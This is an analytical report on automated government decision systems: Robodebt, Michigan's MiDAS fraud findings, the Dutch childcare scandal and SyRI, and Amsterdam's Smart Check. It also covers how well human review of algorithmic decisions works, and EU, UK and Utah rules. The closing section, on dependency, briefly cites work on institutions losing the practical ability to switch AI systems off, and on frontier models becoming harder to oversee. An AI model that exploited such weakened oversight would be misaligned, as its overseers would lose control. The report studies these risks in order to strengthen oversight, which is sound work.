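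The inquiry also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the submission to Cabinet, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The agency cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who was the social services minister in 2015 and later became prime minister. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution, partly because their key admissions to investigators are not admissible in a criminal trial.

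Both findings concern deception, and neither involves a bribe. Australian law defines corrupt conduct more broadly than the misuse of power for private gain, so the two officials might not count as corrupt under Klitgaard's or Transparency International's definitions. According to the royal commission, public servants were under intense pressure to deliver savings. A government that worried only about bribes would have found nothing wrong with the software, because nobody had paid for it to favour anyone and it applied the same formula to every file.

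### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Robodebt issued debt notices, but the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went further and found people in Michigan guilty of fraud. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy (2024), the system was meant to increase efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue for the state's unemployment agency.

From October 2013, MiDAS decided fraud cases on its own, which is the last of the four steps. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that MiDAS also searched through six years of old claims, so some of the accusations concerned benefits from 2007. According to Bridge Michigan (2024), the state later acknowledged that no human had checked the computer's conclusions and that the system had imposed large fines automatically. State law at the time allowed fines of up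 to four times the disputed benefit.

Lawsuits against the agency described a method like Robodebt's. MiDAS could spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks and then treat honest weekly reports as false. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, and could record fraud by default if no answer came in time. Fraud normally requires intent to deceive, and an unanswered questionnaire is very poor evidence of that.

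MiDAS produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases before the agency stopped deciding them automatically in August 2015. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that the state found an error rate of 93 per cent in an initial review. According to InsuranceNewsNet, this rate applied only to findings that no human had reviewed. By early 2017 the state had confirmed more than 20,000 false findings. Later counts, including the Ford School's, put the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. If the first 20,000 came mainly from fully automatic decisions, as the 93 per cent rate suggests, many of the cases that staff had handled were also wrong.

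The state auditor reached a similar figure by looking at appeals. In February 2016 the auditor found that only 8 per cent of appeals had upheld the fraud finding, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). This measure alone would exaggerate the problem, since innocent people are more likely to appeal. But in April the auditor added that during 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so many of them had missed the deadline to appeal. A low number of appeals would therefore not have shown that the findings were right.

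The agency also had fewer people to notice the errors or answer questions. According to press accounts, it cut about a third of its staff, some 400 people, around the time MiDAS came into use. The cuts may have been the intended saving, but the agency lost experienced caseworkers just as its new system began to generate disputes.

Automatic findings lasted less than two years, but compensation took far longer. In February 2017 the state settled a lawsuit by a trade union, a legal centre and several of the accused, promising to notify people of accusations and give them time to respond. The class action for damages continued, and in 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the claimants could recover money from the state. State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement that October, and a judge gave it final approval in January 2024. Michigan Public (2022) reported that the settlement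 covered only people from whom the state had first taken money after a certain date. Divided among all 40,000 people, it would have come to $500 each.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case involved a program that learned from data, but the program was only one cause of the harm. Dutch parents pay for childcare and receive an income-related benefit from the tax authority, usually in advance. From 2013 the authority used a risk model to choose which applications its staff would examine. The model was trained on past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and it gave each new application a risk score. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores, but were not told why the model had rated them as risky.

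One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in July 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Parents had to live in the country legally to qualify, but the tax authority could check that without using nationality to predict mistakes. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021. Separately from the model, officials had also used nationality to search for organised fraud.

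A high score led to an inspection, but the size of any debt depended on how the tax authority read the law. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the authority demanded the whole year's benefit back. Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year. The state covers €10,000, and the parents pay €1,800 of the remaining €2,000. The missing €200 is about 1.7 per cent of the total cost. A proportional rule would reduce the benefit by the same percentage, so the family would repay €167. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it would owe €10,000.

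The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. When officials suspected a childminding agency of fraud, they sometimes stopped payments to all the parents who used it, without examining each case. They also refused affordable repayment plans to parents they had labelled, sometimes on thin evidence, as fraudulent or grossly negligent.

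The model and the repayment rule caused different harms, and removing one would have left the other:

| | Harsh repayment rule | Proportional repayment rule |
|---|---|---|
| With the risk model | Foreign nationals face more inspections, and small mistakes can ruin them | Foreign nationals face more inspections, but small mistakes cost little |
| Without the risk model | Families whom officials select in other ways can still be ruined | Inspections may still be unfair, but small mistakes cost little |

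The model therefore affected who came under suspicion, while the law and the officials who applied it determined how much a family lost. A fairer model would not have stopped officials from billing parents €10,000 for a €200 shortfall. The discrimination was still wrong in itself, even where a family lost no money.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the system wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. That figure includes accusations from the group investigations as well as from the model. Parents, their lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament exposed the scandal over several years. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the government, parliament and the administrative courts had all failed the families, and the cabinet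 resigned the following month.

### The court ruling on SyRI

SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a Dutch system separate from the tax authority's model. It combined data from several government bodies, including records on tax, benefits, debts and housing, to find people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud. It sent their names to the agencies, which decided whether to investigate. Municipalities used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods.

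On 5 February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. Civil liberties groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers had brought the case. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the law too opaque to justify the intrusion on privacy. The government would not disclose how the risk model worked or which indicators it used, and nobody had to tell people that the system had flagged them. The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI.

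The court did not need to find that SyRI had accused the wrong people. This is an advantage of challenging a system's legal basis, because individuals can seldom prove that a secret score was wrong. In Australia, by contrast, the tribunal corrected one debt after another while the rule that produced them stayed in place.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began developing Smart Check, a model that would select welfare applications for investigation, and designed it to avoid another scandal. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find more real errors among them, and avoid discrimination. It also hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents from facing debt collection.

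The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. Its design let staff see how each characteristic affected the score. In *Researchworthiness*, its public Algorithm Register entry on the system, the city promised three human checks. One enforcement officer would decide whether a flagged application deserved an investigation, a second would carry it out, and someone from another department would make the final decision. Smart Check therefore only flagged applications for possible investigation, though it took over screening that caseworkers had done.

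Leaving out nationality did not make the first version fair. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* obtained these results for it:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
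| Wrongly flagged, as a share of flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and on Dutch applicants by the fourth. Chouldechova's result for COMPAS explains why no version could be equally fair by every measure. Amsterdam openly chose to equalise the second measure, because its main concern was how many people in each group would be investigated unnecessarily.

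To do this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications with serious errors, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse for applications without serious errors. In tests, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared. Lighthouse Reports found that the change also made the model less fair to full-time parents, a group the city had not tried to correct for.

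The city consulted the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte, its data protection officer and a privacy commission, and all three approved. Objections from the Participation Council, whose 15 members included benefit recipients and their advocates, led the city to remove several variables, including age. In March 2022 the Participation Council still called for an end to the experiment, arguing that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Similarly low base rates make most flags on officials wrong. The city went ahead. Members of the elected city council learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start, after years of work.

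In the pilot in mid-2023, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and the results were poor:

- it flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the aim was to investigate fewer;
- it was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, despite a 20 per cent advantage in earlier internal tests;
- it was 22 per cent more likely to flag women wrongly than men;
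- it was now more likely to flag Dutch applicants wrongly than non-Dutch ones, the opposite of the original bias.

Lighthouse Reports blames the excess flags on a threshold that was too low. More than half of the past cases used in training had deserved investigation, while caseworkers had normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Raising the threshold would have been easy, but the new biases were harder to explain.

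Some of them may have been due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and Smart Check wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, a difference of about 22 per cent. Even if the model treated the sexes identically, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. These counts are invented, but they show how little a pilot of this size can establish about fairness to small groups. The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing, which would have helped settle the question.

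Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later said that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been very hard to justify. The decision was reasonable even if part of the bias was due to chance, because the model was also no better than caseworkers at finding errors. The city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Caseworkers resumed screening without difficulty after only a few months away from it.

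### How caseworkers compare

When Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, it went back to relying on caseworkers, whose past choices had been biased. The city had examined those choices when it tested its model, and found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. According to Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, more than half of the investigations prompted by caseworkers' suspicions found no wrongdoing. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that going back to caseworkers meant choosing a biased process. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why AI should be held to a higher standard than people.

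The objection is strong, and the Amsterdam figures partly support it, but they do not show that the model was the better choice. In early tests the model was biased against different groups than the caseworkers were, and in the pilot its biases were much like theirs. It flagged more people without being noticeably more accurate. This evidence gave the city no good reason to prefer the model or to be satisfied with its staff.

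Accounts differ on whether the pilot tested the model and caseworkers on the same applications. According to the Pulitzer Center's article, a human reviewed each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports, which worked on the same investigation, writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The city's register supports Lighthouse's account, since it describes officers checking applications only after the model had labelled them. If Lighthouse is right, the model can only be compared with caseworkers' earlier record, and the people who applied in 2023 may have differed from earlier applicants.

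A better test would assign applications at random to either caseworkers or the model. Investigators who did not know which had flagged a file would then examine the flagged files, along with a sample of unflagged ones to estimate how many errors each method missed. Amsterdam could run this test without doing more harm than its ordinary checks do.

Michigan's review compared human and automated judgment more directly, because people re-examined cases that MiDAS had decided alone and rejected 93 per cent of its findings. The reviewers knew about the scandal, which may have made them more lenient, but leniency is unlikely to explain most of such a large difference. The 40,000 total suggests that human involvement did not guarantee a correct finding either.

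In Australia, Robodebt differed from the earlier process mainly in the evidence it used. Before Robodebt, staff could ask an employer how much someone had earned in a particular fortnight. They surely made mistakes, and the royal commission did not publish an error rate for them to compare with the system's. But Robodebt often raised a debt without asking the employer, and much of the saving came from skipping this step. Caseworkers required to divide annual incomes by 26 without asking questions would have produced the same false debts more slowly.

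One benefit of building Smart Check was that the city measured its caseworkers' bias, which it did only because it needed a baseline for the model. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed publication several times.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city and opposed the project, suggested using the technology to find people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied. People wrongly flagged by such a model would receive an unnecessary letter about a benefit, whereas people wrongly flagged by Smart Check could face a demand for bank records or a home visit.

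## What human review of automated decisions achieves

Michigan used a computer system to find people guilty of fraud without anyone checking the findings, while Amsterdam promised that three officials would handle each flagged application. Most governments promise a level of human review between these two. The protection that review gives depends mainly on the reviewers' working conditions, which official promises rarely cover.

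### What a reviewer needs

An office can truthfully say that a human decides even when that person lacks something a proper review requires. Suppose a system recommends stopping a woman's housing benefit because a second adult seems to live at her address. The official reviewing the case needs the reason for the flag, the records behind it, and time to read them. The official must also know that a lodger and a partner count differently, have the authority to reject the recommendation, and face no penalty for doing so.

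| The reviewer needs | How it can disappear while the rule stays |
|---|---|
| Information | The screen shows a score of 87 without reasons, or a summary that the same system wrote |
| Time | The office takes on more files but no more staff |
| Competence | Experienced caseworkers leave, as many did in Michigan, and their successors have only ever approved recommendations |
| Authority | The reviewer can correct an address, but only a manager can reverse the result |
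| No penalty | Rejecting a recommendation requires a written explanation and slows the reviewer down, while approving one takes a click |

Even a little extra effort can discourage reviewers from correcting an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took more work. An agency that makes reviewers fill in a text box whenever they reject the AI's recommendation may therefore weaken its own review, even if it only wanted better records.

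### Green's survey of oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. An agency can escape such a rule by adding a person who approves everything. Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, which they usually already had in high-stakes settings. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input. None defines the term precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all relevant information for themselves.

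Green doubts that even this kind of review helps much. People often judge wrongly whether to follow or overrule an algorithm. Explanations can make them trust a wrong recommendation more, and training reduces over-reliance without removing it. Asking for such review also involves a contradiction. In the Loomis case, the Wisconsin court accepted the use of a risk score partly because the sentence would have been the same without it, but a score that never changes a sentence has no purpose.

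Green also argues that a promise of human review makes a bad system easier to adopt and shifts the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies that supplied the system blamed the investigators, who had been careless but had not chosen the system. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

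Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human review works, and then obtain public approval. Few of the systems in earlier sections would have passed this test. It also makes the value of human review measurable.

### Three minutes a file

Arithmetic can show that a promised review is impossible. If an agency's system produces 600 decisions a day and five reviewers each have six hours a day to review them, they have 5 × 6 × 60 = 1,800 minutes, or three minutes per file. If the volume doubles with the same staff, they have 90 seconds per file.

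Court staff already review some cases in minutes, without any automation. When someone does not respond to a debt lawsuit, the court can rule for the creditor by default after staff check the creditor's papers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that staff lawyers at the Los Angeles court have four minutes to verify over a dozen requirements in each case, with files that average about 55 pages. Research assistants who carefully checked 188 of these cases needed 14.1 minutes per case. The creditor had won all 188, but 4 per cent of the cases had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and in 10 per cent the court should have awarded less.

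At 14.1 minutes a file, the five reviewers in this invented example could properly check about 128 files a day. The example assumes that 5 per cent of the system's decisions are wrong, that the reviewers pick files at random and approve the rest without a proper check, and that a proper check always finds the mistake.

| | 600 files a day | 1,200 files a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time available per file | 3 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
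| Share of files properly checked | 21% | 11% |
| Wrong decisions made | 30 | 60 |
| Wrong decisions caught | about 6 | about 6 |
| Wrong decisions that take effect | about 24 | about 54 |

The number of uncaught mistakes more than doubles, even though the system is no less accurate and the reviewers work just as hard. Checking all 1,200 files properly would take 47 reviewers. An agency that introduced the system to save money is unlikely to hire that many, so it would do better to check fewer files properly and disclose that it does not review the rest.

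### How people respond to wrong advice

Automation bias can lead a person to act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, or to fail to act because the system raised no alarm. The second mistake matters for tools that search for corruption, because an auditor who relies on them may stop looking at contracts they haven't flagged.

Most of the clearest measurements come from medicine, where researchers can compare answers with a known diagnosis. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

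Advice from language models has similar effects. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Because their other three cases came with sound advice, the drop in the cases with errors was probably closer to 28 points. About 70 per cent of the doctors consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

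In a trial published in March 2026, which is closer to the work of a public office, caseworkers answered questions with the help of chatbot suggestions whose accuracy the researchers varied from 53 to 100 per cent. Without suggestions, caseworkers were right 49 per cent of the time. Suggestions that were at least 96 per cent accurate raised this by 27 points, but caseworkers still got about a quarter of answers wrong because they ignored many correct suggestions. On the easy questions, which unaided caseworkers answered best, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. Telling staff to be more sceptical would make them follow fewer wrong suggestions, but would probably also make them ignore more correct ones.

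Other results are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was weak or absent when experts did a task from their own job, and five of the nine studies used paid online participants with no stake in the result. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial of a chatbot used before specialist consultations. Doctors' notes looked much the same with or without its help, which suggests that the doctors did not simply copy its assessments. Reviewers in a busy agency have the experts' training, but with 90 seconds per file they may behave more like the online participants.

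The best example from government is a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault gave staff some wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about each family, so they did not depend on the score to understand the case.

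### When the reviewer can look it up

Worledge and colleagues also tested whether a language model could help with the Los Angeles reviews. They gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and twelve real cases each. Half worked alone, while the others saw a recommendation on each legal requirement, with quotations the software had found in the creditor's papers.

The assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and about a quarter faster. They caught 94 per cent of the cases in which the creditor asked the court for more than the original claim allowed, compared with 61 per cent for the unassisted students. They accepted some wrong recommendations that they would probably have rejected on their own, but they caught most of the software's mistakes. For a few requirements, there were not enough defective cases to show whether the assistance helped students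 find them.

The students had up to ten minutes a case, which is more than court staff have. When time ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. The researchers had to choose some rule, but an agency that used this one would decide in the creditor's favour whenever its staff were too busy to finish checking.

This experiment weakens Green's general claim that people cannot review automated decisions effectively. One of Green's reasons is that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making a prediction oneself. That is true of a risk score, because no document can show whether a defendant will return to court, but a reviewer can easily check a claim that the last payment was on 4 December when the page that gives the date is one click away. Human review should therefore work better for checking a bidder's certificates or a claimant's payslips than for judging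 whether someone is likely to commit fraud. Robodebt's errors were checkable, but the department had stopped asking for the evidence.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

Reviewers may also accept some recommendations more readily than others. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in the Netherlands by asking people to make decisions about teachers. Participants saw a prediction of each teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, and other evidence that contradicted one of the predictions.

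In the first experiment, 605 members of the public were no more likely to follow the algorithm's advice than the expert's. This shows that the machine had no special authority, but not that participants used either source well. The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when it concerned a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, and it was about as strong with human advice as with an algorithm's.

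The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not show the pattern. They took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that it had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, the improvement may fade as people forget the scandal. The evidence that officials follow advice selectively is therefore weaker than the evidence that the general public does, though Kentucky's judges did respond differently to the same advice about Black and white defendants.

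Selective adherence is hard to detect without comparing many decisions. An official who confirms a flag on a migrant family and clears a similar one on a Dutch family may have a good reason each time.

The bias can also come from the AI. *BiasLab* (2026) describes a hiring study in which people chose candidates from different groups at equal rates when they had no AI help. When a racially biased AI advised them, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time. Adding a human to a biased system can therefore leave nearly all of the bias in place while attributing the final decision to a person.

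### Why agreeing is safer than overruling

For a fraud officer, wrongly overruling the system is much more dangerous than wrongly following it. If the officer clears a flagged claimant who turns out to be cheating, the file shows that the officer ignored a warning. If the officer confirms a flag on an innocent person, the officer has only followed the system, as everyone else in the office did, and the mistake may never come to light unless the claimant appeals.

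Suppose an officer reviewing a claimant flagged for fraud thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the flag is mistaken. Wrongly clearing a cheat would bring the officer 10 units of trouble, and wrongly confirming the flag would bring 1. The expected trouble is 0.3 × 10 = 3 units from clearing the claimant and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 units from confirming the flag. An officer who cares only about staying out of trouble will therefore confirm the flag, even though it is probably wrong. Clearing the claimant is safer for the officer only if the officer is more than about 91 per cent sure the claimant is innocent.

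Ozer and colleagues cite a school therapist who was reluctant to go against an AI's assessment that a student might be suicidal, because of the possible liability. But their own experiments found no sign that following an algorithm protects a judge from public blame, and little sign that overruling it brings more blame. People blamed a judge who had overruled the algorithm no more than one who had agreed with it or one who had overruled a probation officer. If officials are punished for overruling a system, the punishment probably comes from managers, auditors, lawyers and newspapers. That would make reform easier, since an agency can change how its managers treat mistakes more easily than it can change public opinion.

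A manager could start by checking equal numbers of randomly chosen decisions where a reviewer agreed with the system and where the reviewer overruled it. The agency could also slip in test files with known errors and count how many each reviewer catches. Reviewers would then face some risk for agreeing carelessly, as well as for overruling the system.

A reviewer with real power to reverse a tender score can sell the reversal, so effective human review restores some of the discretion that the software was supposed to remove. A reviewer without real power has little to sell but cannot stop someone who has rigged the system. Recording the reviewer's name and reason for every reversal would help expose corrupt reviewers, but it will also frighten honest ones into approving everything unless the agency scrutinises approvals as closely.

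### What the law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for certain contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that national or EU law authorises. A public agency would often rely on the third exception, which requires the authorising law to contain suitable safeguards. Under the other two, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. Under European guidance, the article still covers decisions that receive only a token human check, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

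In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made the EU's limits on fully automated decisions harder to avoid. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that lenders used to decide whether to grant loans. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A welfare office that nearly always follows a risk score could face the same argument, even if an official signs every letter. The office would need to show that its reviewers weigh other evidence and sometimes reach a different result.

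Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret the output, guard against automation bias, and disregard or stop the system. A separate article requires the agency using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The original text applied these duties to systems used in areas such as benefits and courts from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed an amending package, the digital omnibus, in November 2025, and Parliament and the member states backed it in 2026. It delays the start to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028.

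*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that Article 14 covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy. An overseer therefore has to consider discrimination law, which depends heavily on context, and cannot simply apply the developer's statistical definition of fairness. This is hard for someone who sees one file at a time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes between a human "in the loop", who approves each decision, "on the loop", who watches for exceptions, and "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Only the human over the loop is well placed to notice that a system flags one group twice as often as another.

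The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Britain's rules by replacing the country's version of Article 22, with effect from February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by automated means alone, though stricter limits remain where they use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. They must tell the person affected about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful" human involvement.

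| Law | When a human must act | What the reviewer must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Before the decision, unless an exception applies; otherwise usually when the person asks | Weigh the case and change the result |
| AI Act, Article 14 | While a high-risk system is in use | Understand, question, disregard and stop the system |
| UK Act of 2025 | For most decisions, after the person asks | Reconsider the case and change the result |

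The British change moves much of the work to the people affected. A confident claimant with good records may get a careful second look, which could be better than a three-minute check of every file. But people who never open the letter get no second look, and in Australia and Michigan there were many such people. None of the three laws limits how many files an agency may give one reviewer, so an agency could satisfy the wording of each and still give its staff only 90 seconds per case.

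### Utah's schedule for reducing review

Utah has an official policy of reducing human review as an AI system treats more patients. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026) that the state had let an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

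The pilot makes treatment easier to get and is unrelated to corruption among doctors. It moves authority from the second of the four steps, where a system recommends, almost to the fourth, where the system decides alone. The change should be easy to reverse for now, because doctors everywhere still treat acne.

There is a good case for such a schedule. Reviewing every case forever wastes doctors' time if the system is reliable, and the workload example shows how checking every case can become a formality. A written schedule is also more honest than requiring a doctor to approve every case when nobody has time to read the files.

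But 100 patients is a small sample. If doctors find no mistakes among them, the state can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about 3 per cent. If they find none among 500 patients, the limit falls to about 0.6 per cent. Both figures assume that the doctors notice every mistake, and the trial in Pakistan suggests they would not.

The weekly sample can miss problems for weeks. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a week, 1 per cent are unsuitable, and a doctor checks 20. The chance that the sample includes an unsuitable one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. The doctor would take between five and six weeks on average to find the first, and by then the system would have written about 55 unsuitable prescriptions.

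A safe schedule would make each reduction in review depend on results as well as on the number of patients. The state should decide in advance what error rate would bring back full review, and keep enough doctors available to do it. Someone independent of the company should choose the samples at random, with extra checks on unusual cases. Planted errors would show whether the doctors are still paying attention. A new version of the model or a longer list of drugs should restart the count, especially since the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

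Acne treatment is a relatively safe area in which to try this, because a patient can usually see that a cream isn't working and go to a doctor. People whose benefits stop or whose bids fail often can't tell whether the decision was correct. An agency that copied Utah's schedule would therefore receive fewer useful complaints than Utah after reducing its checks, and would need larger samples to learn as much.

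## Why delegated authority is hard to take back

Utah can restore full review of its prescribing system because it still has plenty of doctors who treat acne. Other agencies may have the right to end a system but be unable to do its work themselves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that keeps the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off, but finds it harder and harder to do so because it has no workable alternative.

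Legal reversibility is the power to cancel delegated authority. A minister can sign an order, a legislature can repeal a law, and a court can strike a system down. Practical reversibility is the ability to return the work to people at an acceptable cost, which takes staff, skills, usable records and money. If a minister switches off a system that decides 10,000 benefit claims a week, someone will have to decide the 10,000 that arrive the following week. An institution that can no longer do a task without the system is dependent on it, whatever its legal powers.

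### Where dependency comes from

Expertise can disappear without anyone noticing. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied a company that stopped using its software for fixed-asset accounting, which tracks the value of things like buildings and machines as they age. Managers expected the staff to cope because they were fixed-asset accountants. But the accountants could not complete the task, which caused major problems for clients, according to Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets*. In an earlier paper, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call this latent deskilling, because the loss becomes apparent only once the system is gone. This is one business case, but it suggests that an agency cannot find out just by asking its staff whether they could take over again.

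Delegation is sometimes hard to reverse because the people who used to do the work have gone. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) examines 40 campaigns against particular algorithms, including one against the chatbot of the US National Eating Disorders Association. Activists reported that the chatbot gave harmful advice shortly after the association had dismissed its helpline staff. Disabling a chatbot is easy, but it does not bring back the dismissed staff.

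A government can also become dependent on its supplier, which may own the software, store the records in a format that only its own products can read, or employ the only engineers who know how the system applies local rules. The supplier may also lose little when the system fails. After courts ruled against Arkansas's use of an algorithm that had cut people's care, the state, not the developer, paid the whole $460,000 settlement.

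Governments also rewrite rules and budgets around a system. Albania plans to stop asking bidders for certificates because Diella will gather the information from public registers. If the offices that issue the certificates then cut staff, they would have to hire again to restore the old tender procedure. Australia had counted on Robodebt's savings before the scheme began, so ending it meant finding the money elsewhere. Jedlička (2026) notes in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such lock-in often results less from a technology's superiority than from sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate with others.

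Finally, an agency can lose its human baseline, the record of how well people do the same task. Amsterdam could compare Smart Check with its caseworkers because they had screened applications until shortly before the pilot. After ten years of automation, the city would have had only old figures on caseworkers who had mostly left.

In 2020, students protested against grades that an algorithm had assigned. The British exam boards withdrew those grades and used teachers' assessments instead. They could do this within days because teachers had already assessed every student.

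### Losing control through success

Wuttke and colleagues treat dependency as one of three connected problems. If nobody can assess how a system decides, the agency using it may not notice that it should stop. If people cannot contest decisions, the agency also hears about fewer errors. Dependency makes it hard to act even on errors that everyone can see. All three problems tend to grow with the system's competence. Governments want capable systems, but the more a system's expertise exceeds theirs, the harder it is to monitor or overrule.

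A competent system also gives the agency a reason to employ fewer experts, which makes the "failure by success" that Wuttke and colleagues describe harder to reverse. The failure could affect what governments are able to do or what citizens think of them. Wuttke and colleagues tested the effect on citizens' views in a United Kingdom experiment with 1,198 participants after exclusions.

Each participant read three descriptions of public services, covering tax returns, welfare applications and bail. In each description, either people or AI did the work, chosen at random. Some of the AI versions described only benefits, such as faster refunds and lower costs. Others added a paragraph about one of the three problems.

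| | People do the work | AI, benefits only | AI, benefits and dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government (average) | 3.21 | 3.71 | Below 3.21 |
| Perceived loss of control (average, 1 to 7) | 4.14 | About 4.5 | 5.43 |
| Share who felt a loss of control | 45.4% | Not given | 81.6% |

Describing the benefits therefore raised both trust and the sense of lost control. It also reduced the share who wanted the state to use more AI from 45.4 to 23 per cent, perhaps because participants thought the state in the description already used enough. The paper also gives 45.4 per cent as the share who felt a loss of control, so one of the figures may be a misprint. When the text described any of the three problems, between 65.6 and 70.5 per cent wanted less AI.

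The experiment measured attitudes and did not test whether tasks are actually hard to take back from a machine. The text describing dependency was also strongly worded. In the tax version, the government had dismissed many auditors, the system had made errors with self-employed people's returns, and none of the remaining staff could find the cause. Participants may have been reacting to the errors and dismissals as much as to the difficulty of going back.

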